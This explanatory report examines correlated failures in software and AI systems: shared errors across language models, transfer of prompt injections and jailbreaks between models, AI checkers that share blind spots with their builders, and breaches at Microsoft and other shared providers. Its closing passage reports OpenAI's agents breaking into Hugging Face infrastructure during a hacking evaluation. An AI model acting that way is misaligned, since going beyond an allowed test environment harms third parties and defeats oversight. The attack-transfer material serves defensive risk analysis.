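*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and found that versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have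 if their failures were independent. Advocates of multiversion programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. In a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using a different AI programmer did not help much with those parts, because every one worked from the same specification.

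Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, however, two out of three would be expected to fail together less than once per million cases.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 problems with twelve models. Groups of three or five programs written by different models gained 43% to 44% of the reliability they would have gained if their failures were independent. When one model wrote the whole group, the figure was below 30%. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, but an organization that assumes independent failures will get somewhat less than half the gain it expects.

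Commercial products written by different companies look better by another measure, the number of published flaws they share. In 18 years of records for 11 operating systems in the US National Vulnerability Database, several combinations of systems shared few flaws. Nearly all applications with flaws published in 2007 had a substitute that did the same job, and most substitutes either lacked the flaw or needed different attack code. Running the same product on two operating systems provided less diversity, because both versions had the flaw more than 80% of the time, though the attack code usually differed.

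These counts support the 1% figure in the two-operating-system example better than the programming experiments do, but they cover only flaws that somebody found and reported. They also provide little evidence about components that both systems use. Birman and Schneider point out that a common standard is a monoculture. Security software used across different systems can be one too, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024. Two cloud providers with separate staff and data centers may still share a flaw through a library, a chip or a protocol.

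### Mistakes that AI models share

AI models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Choosing among the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, cannot solve those 17 problems.

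Chen also estimated the rate of total failure from how often each pair of models failed together, which gave only 2.3%. Pairwise rates are a poor guide because chance overlaps between pairs and problems that defeat every model can produce the same rates. The same distinction matters for the three security barriers discussed earlier, which let through only 0.1% of attacks if they fail independently. If instead 1% of attacks get past every barrier on the market and the remaining failures are independent, three barriers that each still miss 10% of attacks let through 1.07%, and a fourth lowers that only to 1.01%.

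The 5.2% is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, and a faulty answer key would also make every model appear wrong. But Chen found the same effect in programming, where 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 problems. At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but when Chen removed the answer choices from 79 of them, every model failed on the same 10. Real work seldom comes with answer choices, so the higher figures are probably the better guide.

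Voting works poorly when models differ in quality. Chen found that three models voting together scored, on average, below the best of the three, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

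*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Part of this agreement comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often than models from different companies. Highly accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An organization that hires the two best vendors may therefore get less variety than one that hires a strong vendor and a mediocre one, though the mediocre vendor's answers would be less accurate.

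Tempting questions don't seem to be the whole explanation, because people's errors are much less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, while the figure for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. That test included GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect newer models to differ more from each other.

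Low correlation would not by itself make a second model useful. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

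Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim in 4% of cases. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for two models of the same family (models that share a developer and a design) and 0.26 for models of different families. At those correlations, both models would accept 9.8% of false claims if they were from the same family and 8.2% if they were from different families. Adding a second model therefore roughly halves the 20% error rate, and choosing it from another family reduces the rate only a little more.

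The measured rates were similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. A second way of reading the models' judgments reversed the order, giving 8.4% within families and 8.9% across. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair. The second model's accuracy matters as much as its family. By the formula, a checker from the same family that errs 15% of the time is as good as one from another family that errs 20% of the time.

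Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that an organization can run without knowing the right answers. The organization asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as agreement on the truth.

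### Attacks that work on more than one model

These studies measure errors that models make when nobody is attacking them. An attacker searches for an input that makes a model fail, so the rate of shared errors is only a rough guide to whether one attack will work on several models. The common attacks are jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

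The best evidence on attacks by people comes from a public competition in which 464 participants tried prompt injections on 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had already beaten and which model it was tried on next. The 44 attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models, Qwen3 VL, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Claude Opus 4.5.

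Transfer rates of 44% to 81% are high, given that attacks do not always work twice even on the same model. But the sample of 44 attacks is small, and participants could adapt a trick that worked on one model for use on the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. The rules also let attackers see more of the model's task than most real attackers would.

Computer-generated attack text transfers much less well across model families than text written by people. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized such text against a small open-weight Qwen model. The text worked on larger Qwen models about 25% to 36% of the time, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its highest success rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reason may be that people tend to exploit how models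 follow instructions in general, while automated optimization finds quirks of one family's weights. Using a model from a different vendor offers real protection against computer-generated attacks.

Similarity between two models predicts whether jailbreaks transfer between them better than their brand names do. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers 380 pairs drawn from 20 open-weight models. Some dissimilar pairs were vulnerable to the same strong jailbreaks, but none of the highly similar pairs resisted them. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among the larger models.

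Models become more alike when their developers train them on the outputs of the same model, a common practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect by counting how many distinct attacks it takes to break every model in a group. The group is a monoculture if one attack breaks them all, even if different companies built them, and is as diverse as possible if each model needs its own attack.

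An attacker needed 5.4 distinct attacks on average for a group of eight models from five developers. Training all eight on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, reduced the number to 4.1, and further training on outputs of a Claude model reduced it to 3.8. In a less varied group of six, five of them Qwen models, the number fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. In a separate group of small models, the collective measure fell by 15% while the average model became only 5% easier to break on its own. A developer who tests each model separately would therefore miss most of the change. The experiments gave the attacker full access to the models, so they apply more directly to open-weight models than to hosted ones.

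### Two vendors as insurance

An organization that pays for a second AI vendor should be clear about which risk it wants to reduce, because protecting against an outage requires a different arrangement than protecting against an attack.

For outages, the second vendor serves as a spare that takes over when the first is down. This works well if the two do not depend on the same cloud provider, which customers need to check because several leading developers rent from the same few companies. The spare model can be somewhat worse than the main one and still be worth having. However, it does not improve accuracy, and it gives attackers a second model to target. Attackers who can cause the switch, or who wait for it, can then attack the weaker model.

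Protecting against attacks requires both models to approve an action before it happens. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of fooling the stronger model and an 8% chance of fooling the weaker one. If the two were independent, it would fool both 0.16% of the time. If attacks that beat the stronger model also beat the weaker one 44% to 81% of the time, as in the competition, it would fool both 0.9% to 1.6% of the time. The second approval would then stop between a fifth and a little over half of the attacks that fool the stronger model, compared with more than nine tenths if the models were independent. That may still justify the cost when the action is a large payment or a change to a power grid. But the organization now stops working whenever either vendor is down, so the same two contracts cannot fully protect against both attacks and outages.

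Adding a second vendor also doesn't protect other organizations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. If every bank uses the same two models, one as a backup for the other, an attack that works on both can affect every bank.

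### AI defenders built on the model they guard

Many organizations now use AI to write software, check it for flaws and monitor it in operation, and one model may do all three jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts the theory behind N-version programming to this arrangement. In its model, the chance that the builder creates a flaw and the checker misses it equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across tasks, which is positive when both tend to do badly on the same tasks.

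The covariance can outweigh the rest. Suppose that on 80% of tasks the builder introduces a flaw 5% of the time and the checker misses it 10% of the time, while on the hard 20% the builder errs half the time and the checker misses 70% of the flaws. On average, the builder errs 14% of the time and the checker misses 22%. Multiplying these averages gives an undetected flaw in 3.1% of tasks, but the true figure is 7.4%, nearly all of it from the hard tasks. Any two parties who find the same things difficult will have this problem. Ghanem hypothesizes that a shared model makes it worse, because a model is less likely to flag errors in the kinds of patterns it tends to write.

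Ghanem calls this a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured it across building, defending and testing together. Related evidence supports it. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found flaws in at least 62% of them and broadly the same kinds of error from each model. That result also suggests that buying the checker from another vendor may not fix the problem, because vendors train on much of the same public code. A group of AI checkers is no safer if they share a model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one bad input can mislead all of them together, so that their agreement looks like confirmation.

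AI defenders can still be very useful. In the final of a 2025 competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real, previously unknown ones. As checks to use alongside them, Ghanem prefers tools that do not learn from examples, such as programs that detect memory errors as they happen, or mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. These tools do not share the model's blind spots, though each covers only the kinds of flaw its makers anticipated. None of them can check whether the specification itself was right, and many of the shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment began there. A person has to judge that, preferably before seeing the AI's answer, since people who read the answer first tend to adopt its assumptions.

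Ghanem also proposes a way to measure the overlap. An organization plants flaws from a source other than the builder, then compares the share the checker misses with the share it misses of the builder's own flaws. In the example above, the checker misses 22% of flaws planted at random and 53% of the builder's, a ratio of 2.4, where 1 would mean independence. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. The vendor of a hosted model decides when that happens, so a checker may stop being independent of the builder without any action by the customer.

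## The same software flaw on hosted and self-hosted systems

Microsoft sells its email software, Exchange, and its document-sharing software, SharePoint, in two forms. Customers can install them on servers they run themselves, or subscribe to Exchange Online and SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs and updates. Because both forms have the same maker and do the same job, attacks on them are a fairer test of hosting than a comparison of unrelated products. Attacks in early 2021 and July 2025 allow such a test.

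### Exchange in 2021

Attackers were using unknown flaws in self-hosted Exchange servers by January 3, 2021, and a researcher told Microsoft about two of them on January 5, according to a timeline by KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a security news site. In the last days of February, the attackers stopped choosing targets one by one and began scanning the whole internet, leaving a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return) on the vulnerable servers they found. Microsoft had planned to release a patch on March 9 but brought it forward to March 2. By the next day tens of thousands of servers had backdoors, and by March 5 at least 30,000 organizations were affected in the United States alone.

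Microsoft stated in *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) that Exchange Online was not vulnerable. Most of the exposed servers belonged to small and medium-sized businesses. Nearly 400,000 servers were vulnerable on March 1, a little over 100,000 on March 9, and about 82,000 on March 12. Cimpanu reported in *Microsoft: 92% of all Exchange servers have been patched or received mitigations* that about 30,000 were left three weeks after the patch. If the number fell steadily between these counts, the average server stayed vulnerable for six or seven days after the patch.

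That was fast by the standards of self-hosted software. Eight months after Microsoft fixed an earlier, similarly dangerous Exchange flaw, owners had patched only 39% of servers, according to figures from the security firm Rapid7 that Cimpanu cites. In 2021, the White House pressed Microsoft to make patching easier, and the company released a tool that applied temporary protection with one click.

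But many owners patched too late, because the mass attack had begun before the patch existed, and a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern of hacking* (July 2021), which blamed Chinese state-backed groups, put the number of affected servers at over a quarter of a million. Far fewer break-ins were confirmed. In late March, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for compromised machines, found backdoors at 34,647 internet addresses (*Exchange Scanning #5*, 2021). That is equivalent to about 9% of the 400,000 servers, though addresses don't correspond exactly to servers and some owners had already cleaned up. Some of the backdoors were on servers that their owners had since patched.

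Hundreds of owners in the United States never managed to remove their backdoors. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted these backdoors by sending the servers commands through them. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software. This was the closest thing to a central repair for self-hosted systems, and it required a court order and reached only a few hundred machines.

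### SharePoint in 2025

The owners of SharePoint servers had more time. Researchers demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on July 8. Attackers had tried to exploit the flaws by July 7, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft identified three groups of attackers based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state. The third began installing ransomware on July 18. The Dutch security firm Eye Security dates the first successful widespread attack to that evening, ten days after the patch.

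*From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) concludes that servers with the July 8 patch should have been immune to the attack waves Eye Security observed, correcting the company's earlier view that the attackers were using flaws that had no patch. But the July 8 patch was incomplete. According to the revision history of Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), Microsoft found ways around it and published more complete fixes from July 19, and SharePoint 2016 was the last supported version to get its update, on July 21. SharePoint Online was not affected.

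The attackers stole each server's machine keys, the secret values it uses to recognize data it created. Anyone with the keys can forge requests that the server will trust, even after the owner installs the patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), therefore told owners to replace the keys, install the patch, replace the keys again and restart the web server. It also told them to search for malicious files by hand, because some would reload at the restart. Every organization that ran its own server had to do all of this itself, while SharePoint Online subscribers had to do none of it.

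Attackers broke into far fewer SharePoint servers than Exchange servers. Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) scanned more than 27,000 servers and confirmed 396 compromised systems (about 1.5%) at 145 organizations in 41 countries. Government bodies made up 30% of the infections. Other counts are of similar size. Shadowserver confirmed more than 300 victims, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and ONYPHE's *Identifying Sharepoint boxes vulnerable to ToolShell, at scale* found 463 vulnerable systems and 141 with a known backdoor among 11,612 tested. All of these scans would miss intruders who left no file behind, and Eye Security warns that the attack could work without one.

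The timing of the patches probably explains much of the difference between the two attacks. A SharePoint owner who installed the July patch within nine days escaped the mass attack, while an Exchange owner who installed the March patch within an hour could already have had a backdoor on the server for several days.

### Why the hosted versions escaped

Microsoft did not explain in its announcements why its hosted versions were safe. Office Watch's *What Exchange Server Hafnium attacks mean to you* asked in 2021 why customers' servers had stayed open to attack for two months when Microsoft's own were unaffected, and predicted that Microsoft would use the attacks to sell cloud hosting. The hosted code may not have had the flaws. Microsoft may also have fixed its own service before it had a patch ready for everyone else, which is easier because the fix only has to work on its own machines. Or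 the attackers may have avoided Exchange Online, since attacking Microsoft's own servers was the most likely way to get caught.

If Microsoft repaired its own service first, the advantage comes from hosting and should recur. If the attackers avoided that service, the advantage would shrink as more customers moved to the cloud and left fewer servers elsewhere to attack, as the economic models of hubs predict. Both attacks also involved the same company, which has no reason to publicize flaws it repairs in its own service. Such repairs often leave no public record because customers have nothing to install. A count of published flaws therefore makes hosted services look safer than they are, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

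Even so, running servers separately did not prevent them from failing together. One set of flaws exposed tens of thousands of organizations that ran their own Exchange servers, all in the same week, and nobody could repair all the servers at once.

### Insurance claims

Insurers can look beyond single attacks because they know which products their customers use and which customers make claims. At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, studied about 40,000 small and medium-sized policyholders over four years, according to TechRadar's *Google Workspace is apparently the best choice for keeping your workplace secured*. At-Bay concluded in *Ranking Email Security Solutions* (2023) that customers with hosted email had significantly fewer security incidents than those who ran their own email servers.

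The size of the gap depends on the hosted service. In At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings Report* (2024), which covers over 55,000 policy-years (one policy-year is one customer insured for one year), customers of Google Workspace, Google's hosted email and office software, had 54% fewer email incidents than average. Customers of Microsoft 365, which includes Exchange Online, had claims 45% more often than average. Users of Microsoft Exchange had 55% more claims than average, according to Mohave County's copy of a news report on the study, *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023*.

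On a scale where the average is 100 claims, Google's customers made 46, Microsoft 365's made 145 and Exchange's made 155. Businesses that ran Exchange claimed 3.4 times as often as Google's customers, but only 7% more often than businesses whose email Microsoft hosted. Another insurer, Coalition, found in 2023 that Microsoft 365 customers were 2.3 times as likely as Google's to make a claim, according to Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters*. The choice between Google's and Microsoft's hosted email therefore seems to matter more than the choice between Microsoft's hosted and self-hosted email.

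Part of the reason is that patching does little to prevent the most common kind of email claim, financial fraud, in which a criminal tricks somebody into sending money. It cost At-Bay's customers an average of $219,000 per case in 2023. A message asking an accountant to pay a false invoice works equally well on a hosted account and on a neglected server. The rankings can also change quickly. At-Bay reported in October 2025 that claims from Google Workspace customers had more than tripled in a year, though Google still did better than Microsoft.

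Customers who choose different products also differ in other ways. At-Bay found that in 2024, businesses with revenue of $100 million to $500 million made email claims more than three times as often as those with under $25 million. Suppose large firms have a claim rate of 3% a year and small firms 1%, whatever email product they use. If 10% of one product's customers are large and 60% of another's are, their claim rates will be 1.2% and 2.2%. The second product will look nearly twice as dangerous even though the software makes no difference. Firms that have moved to the cloud may also have more money or better staff than firms that have not. A study that followed the same firms before and after they moved would remove some of this bias, but a firm that moves its email often replaces its old computers and tightens its passwords at the same time.

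The publishers also have commercial interests. At-Bay has good reason to measure carefully because it loses money if it misjudges which products are dangerous, but it also uses its rankings to advertise. Google distributed the 2023 report on the website where it sells Workspace.

Claims about remote access are harder to interpret. In 2024, 80% of the ransomware attacks on At-Bay's customers came in through a remote access tool, and 83% of those involved a VPN device, the equipment that lets staff connect to an office network from outside. So about two thirds of the attacks came through a VPN device, but this doesn't show how often customers with such a device were breached. If two thirds of At-Bay's customers had one, the figure would be no evidence that the devices are dangerous. Comparing self-hosted with hosted remote access requires knowing how many customers use each.

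### AI servers left open to the internet

Many people now run AI models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and answers requests sent to them. Anyone who connects an Ollama server to the internet without a password lets strangers use the model, and often whatever the model can reach. *Silent Brothers*, a report by the security firm SentinelOne and Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, lists 175,108 such servers in 130 countries. The count covers 293 days of scanning, so it includes machines that were online only briefly. About 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, and roughly half of all the servers could run code or use outside systems.

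The owner of a server risks having data stolen. In May 2026, the security firm Cyera disclosed a flaw that let anyone read an Ollama server's memory with three requests. The memory could contain passwords for other services and other users' conversations. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports Cyera's estimate that about 300,000 Ollama servers were on the open internet. Ollama had released the repair on February 25, ten weeks before Cyera described the flaw, so owners had little reason to treat the update as urgent. During that time, an attacker could have compared the old and new versions of the program to find out what had changed. On Windows, the part of Ollama that installs updates also had an unpatched flaw, and NewMaxx advised users to turn automatic updates off.

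For everyone else, the danger is misuse. A stranger who uses somebody else's Ollama server to write fraudulent emails has no account for a provider to close, and the server's owner probably isn't watching. However, these surveys count exposed servers rather than break-ins. There is also no comparable survey of hosted models, because an internet scan cannot show how many customers have leaked their access keys. The surveys are good evidence that many people who run their own AI servers neglect basic precautions, but weaker evidence of how much harm results.

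### Settings that the provider cannot patch

A cloud customer can make the same mistakes as the owner of an exposed AI server. In August 2025, Censys (2025) counted 9,665 self-hosted SharePoint servers on the internet, about 47% of them on Microsoft's networks. Most of these were probably virtual machines that customers had rented from Microsoft and installed SharePoint on. These customers still had to patch SharePoint themselves, so renting from Microsoft did not protect them from the July attack the way a SharePoint Online subscription would have.

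Customers who combine hosted and self-hosted systems can also carry a weakness from one to the other. Microsoft (2021) warned customers who used Exchange Online but kept an Exchange server for administration that they still had to patch that server. In August 2025, nearly 30,000 Exchange servers lacked a patch for a different flaw, which could let an attacker who already controlled a customer's own server gain greater powers in the connected Exchange Online account (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The customer's server could thus endanger email that Microsoft hosted and had patched.

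Misconfiguration is the main weakness that remains when a provider patches everything it runs. A customer may make a storage folder public, give every employee administrator access or let staff log in with only a password. The provider can't simply correct these settings, because it often can't tell whether the customer chose them deliberately. A public folder of pictures may be intentional at a museum but is almost certainly a mistake at a hospital. The provider can make the safe setting the default, or require a second proof of identity from every administrator. These steps help every customer at once, as a patch does, but customers can usually undo the defaults.

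Suppose a firm with its own servers has a 4% chance each year of a breach through unpatched software and a 3% chance of one through its own settings and passwords. If a hosted service reduces the first risk to 0.5% and leaves the second alone, the firm's total risk falls from about 7% to 3.5%. Better patching by the provider can't bring it below 3%. Moving to the cloud could even raise the 3%, since it usually puts a login page on the open internet and gives staff unfamiliar controls to get wrong. This may help explain the insurers' results. Google and Microsoft both patch their own email services, so the gap in claims between their customers must come mostly from something else, such as default settings, the customers themselves or the attackers' preferences.

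### Less time between a flaw and an attack

Attackers now exploit new flaws sooner. Google's investigations firm, Mandiant, measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it repairs. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* report. A negative number means that the attack came before the patch. By this measure, Exchange in 2021 would be at −58 days and SharePoint in 2025 at −1 day. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. But attackers also exploited 146 serious new flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report*.

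A provider's patching speed still matters even if the average attack begins before the patch exists. It helps the first victims less, but they are usually few and carefully chosen. In both of Microsoft's cases, most of the victims came later, after other groups had learned the method and automated it. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so its release starts a race between the owners who install it and the attackers who study it. A provider that patches its whole service within a day or two has usually finished before the attackers are ready, while the owners of self-hosted servers take weeks or months.

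AI is likely to shorten that race further. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release generally. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program worth more than $100 million for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers do. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes this as differential access, meaning defenders get a capability before attackers, and notes that only a few major technology companies were included. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

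Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* weighed the public evidence in June 2026. It found a real jump in the ability to write exploits, the code that turns a known flaw into a working attack, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing's members reported many more of them but had also spent much more on looking.

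A model that is mainly better at writing exploits makes the days after a patch more dangerous, and those are the days when a provider has its greatest advantage over organizations that patch for themselves. A model that is also better at finding flaws increases the number of patches. If a firm's staff can install ten patches a month and thirty arrive, the firm falls behind by twenty every month. A provider also has more patches to install, but it does the work once for all its customers. However, a provider in a hurry may test its updates less, and a bad update would reach every customer as quickly as a good one.

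Restricting a model to selected defenders helps most when those companies can install the repairs themselves. When a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in a service it hosts, its customers are protected immediately. When the flaw is in software that customers run, the member can only publish a patch and wait for them to install it. They may have little time to do so. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announces the public release, on June 9, of a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, nine weeks after that model, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. A provider can easily update its own machines in nine weeks, but after eight months, owners had installed the 2020 Exchange patch on only 39% of self-hosted servers.

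## Breaches and outages that began at a shared provider

A provider that patches its whole service within days spares its customers work that many owners of self-hosted servers never finish. But customers also inherit the provider's mistakes, and their own patching can't stop an intruder in the systems all tenants share. Six cases since 2023 have unusually detailed public accounts. Three were security failures: the theft of a Microsoft signing key, a flaw in Microsoft's identity system, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. The other three were outages at CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare, none caused by an attacker.

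### The stolen Microsoft key

When a user logs in to an online service, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that proves the user's identity for the rest of the session. The provider signs each token with a secret key. Its mail and file servers accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can make tokens for any user.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used such a key to read email in Exchange Online. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese state. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.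 It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The intrusion depended on two mistakes by Microsoft. First, it failed to retire the key, created in 2016, in March 2021 as planned. Microsoft had been replacing the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, but it stopped that year after a major outage linked to the manual process, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. Second, a consumer key worked on business accounts because Microsoft had begun to list both kinds of key in one place without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Together, they gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

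The breach affected 22 organizations, far fewer than the 2021 attack on self-hosted Exchange servers, which affected at least 30,000 in the United States. Its potential reach was far larger. Microsoft believes the group held back because reading more mailboxes would have raised the risk of detection. An attacker who wanted to do as much damage as possible would have had less reason for restraint, so the number of victims is a poor guide to the worst-case loss.

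The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through a rule its analysts had written, called Big Yellow Taxi, which raised an alert when an unusual application opened a mailbox. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license. The department contacted Microsoft on June 16, and Microsoft took ten more days to work out that somebody was forging tokens. The Commerce Department did not have the license, and Microsoft could not provide records of the earlier activity because it had never collected them. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and some of those it notified mistook the message for spam.

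Once Microsoft understood the problem, it revoked the key, corrected the faulty check and replaced other signing keys between June 24 and July 3. The group almost immediately began phishing its former victims for their passwords, which suggests that it had lost its access. Customers had nothing to install. When attackers stole keys from SharePoint servers in 2025, by contrast, each owner had to replace them.

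Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but still could not explain how the group obtained the key. In September 2023 it said that a snapshot of a crashed system had probably contained the key. It soon realized that it had found no such snapshot, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because other large providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

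That finding is somewhat reassuring about central hosting in general, since a better-run provider might have prevented the theft, but customers could hardly have known which provider had the better controls. The Board also found that providers do not always publish flaws in their own infrastructure when customers have nothing to fix.

### A flaw that crossed tenant boundaries

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the system that Microsoft's business customers use to manage their accounts and permissions. Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that the flaw could have given an attacker full control of nearly any organization's tenant, including its Microsoft 365 data and anything it hosted on Azure. The cause was an old internal mechanism that lets one Microsoft service act for a user of another, combined with an old interface that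 did not properly check which tenant a request came from. Customers had no security setting that would have blocked the attack.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on July 17. Microsoft added further restrictions on August 6 and published an official notice on September 4. Mollema disclosed the details on September 17, so attackers could read them only two months after the fix. When customers install software themselves, the vendor usually has to release the patch and the warning together.

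The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10 and marks it as affecting only a hosted service. Microsoft notified customers that they did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek objects that such a notice can create false confidence in the vendor by making a potentially global compromise sound like a routine repair. According to Practical 365's *Death by Token*, the flaw also went unnoticed throughout Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, its program to improve its own security.

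Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused the flaw. An intruder who changed a tenant's settings or created an account would usually have left an entry in the customer's logs, but one who only read the directory of users, groups and devices would have left no trace that the customer could see. The evidence that nobody took over a tenant is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody copied its directory.

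Mollema thinks attackers probably could not have used the flaw to cross from Microsoft's public cloud into the separate clouds it runs for some countries, because those use their own signing keys. He had no access to one, so he could not test this. If he is right, a provider can still fix flaws centrally while limiting the worst case by dividing its identity system into parts that do not trust one another.

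### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. Over the weekend of July 11 and 12, 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and return a secret code as proof. Some of the exercises turned out to be impossible.

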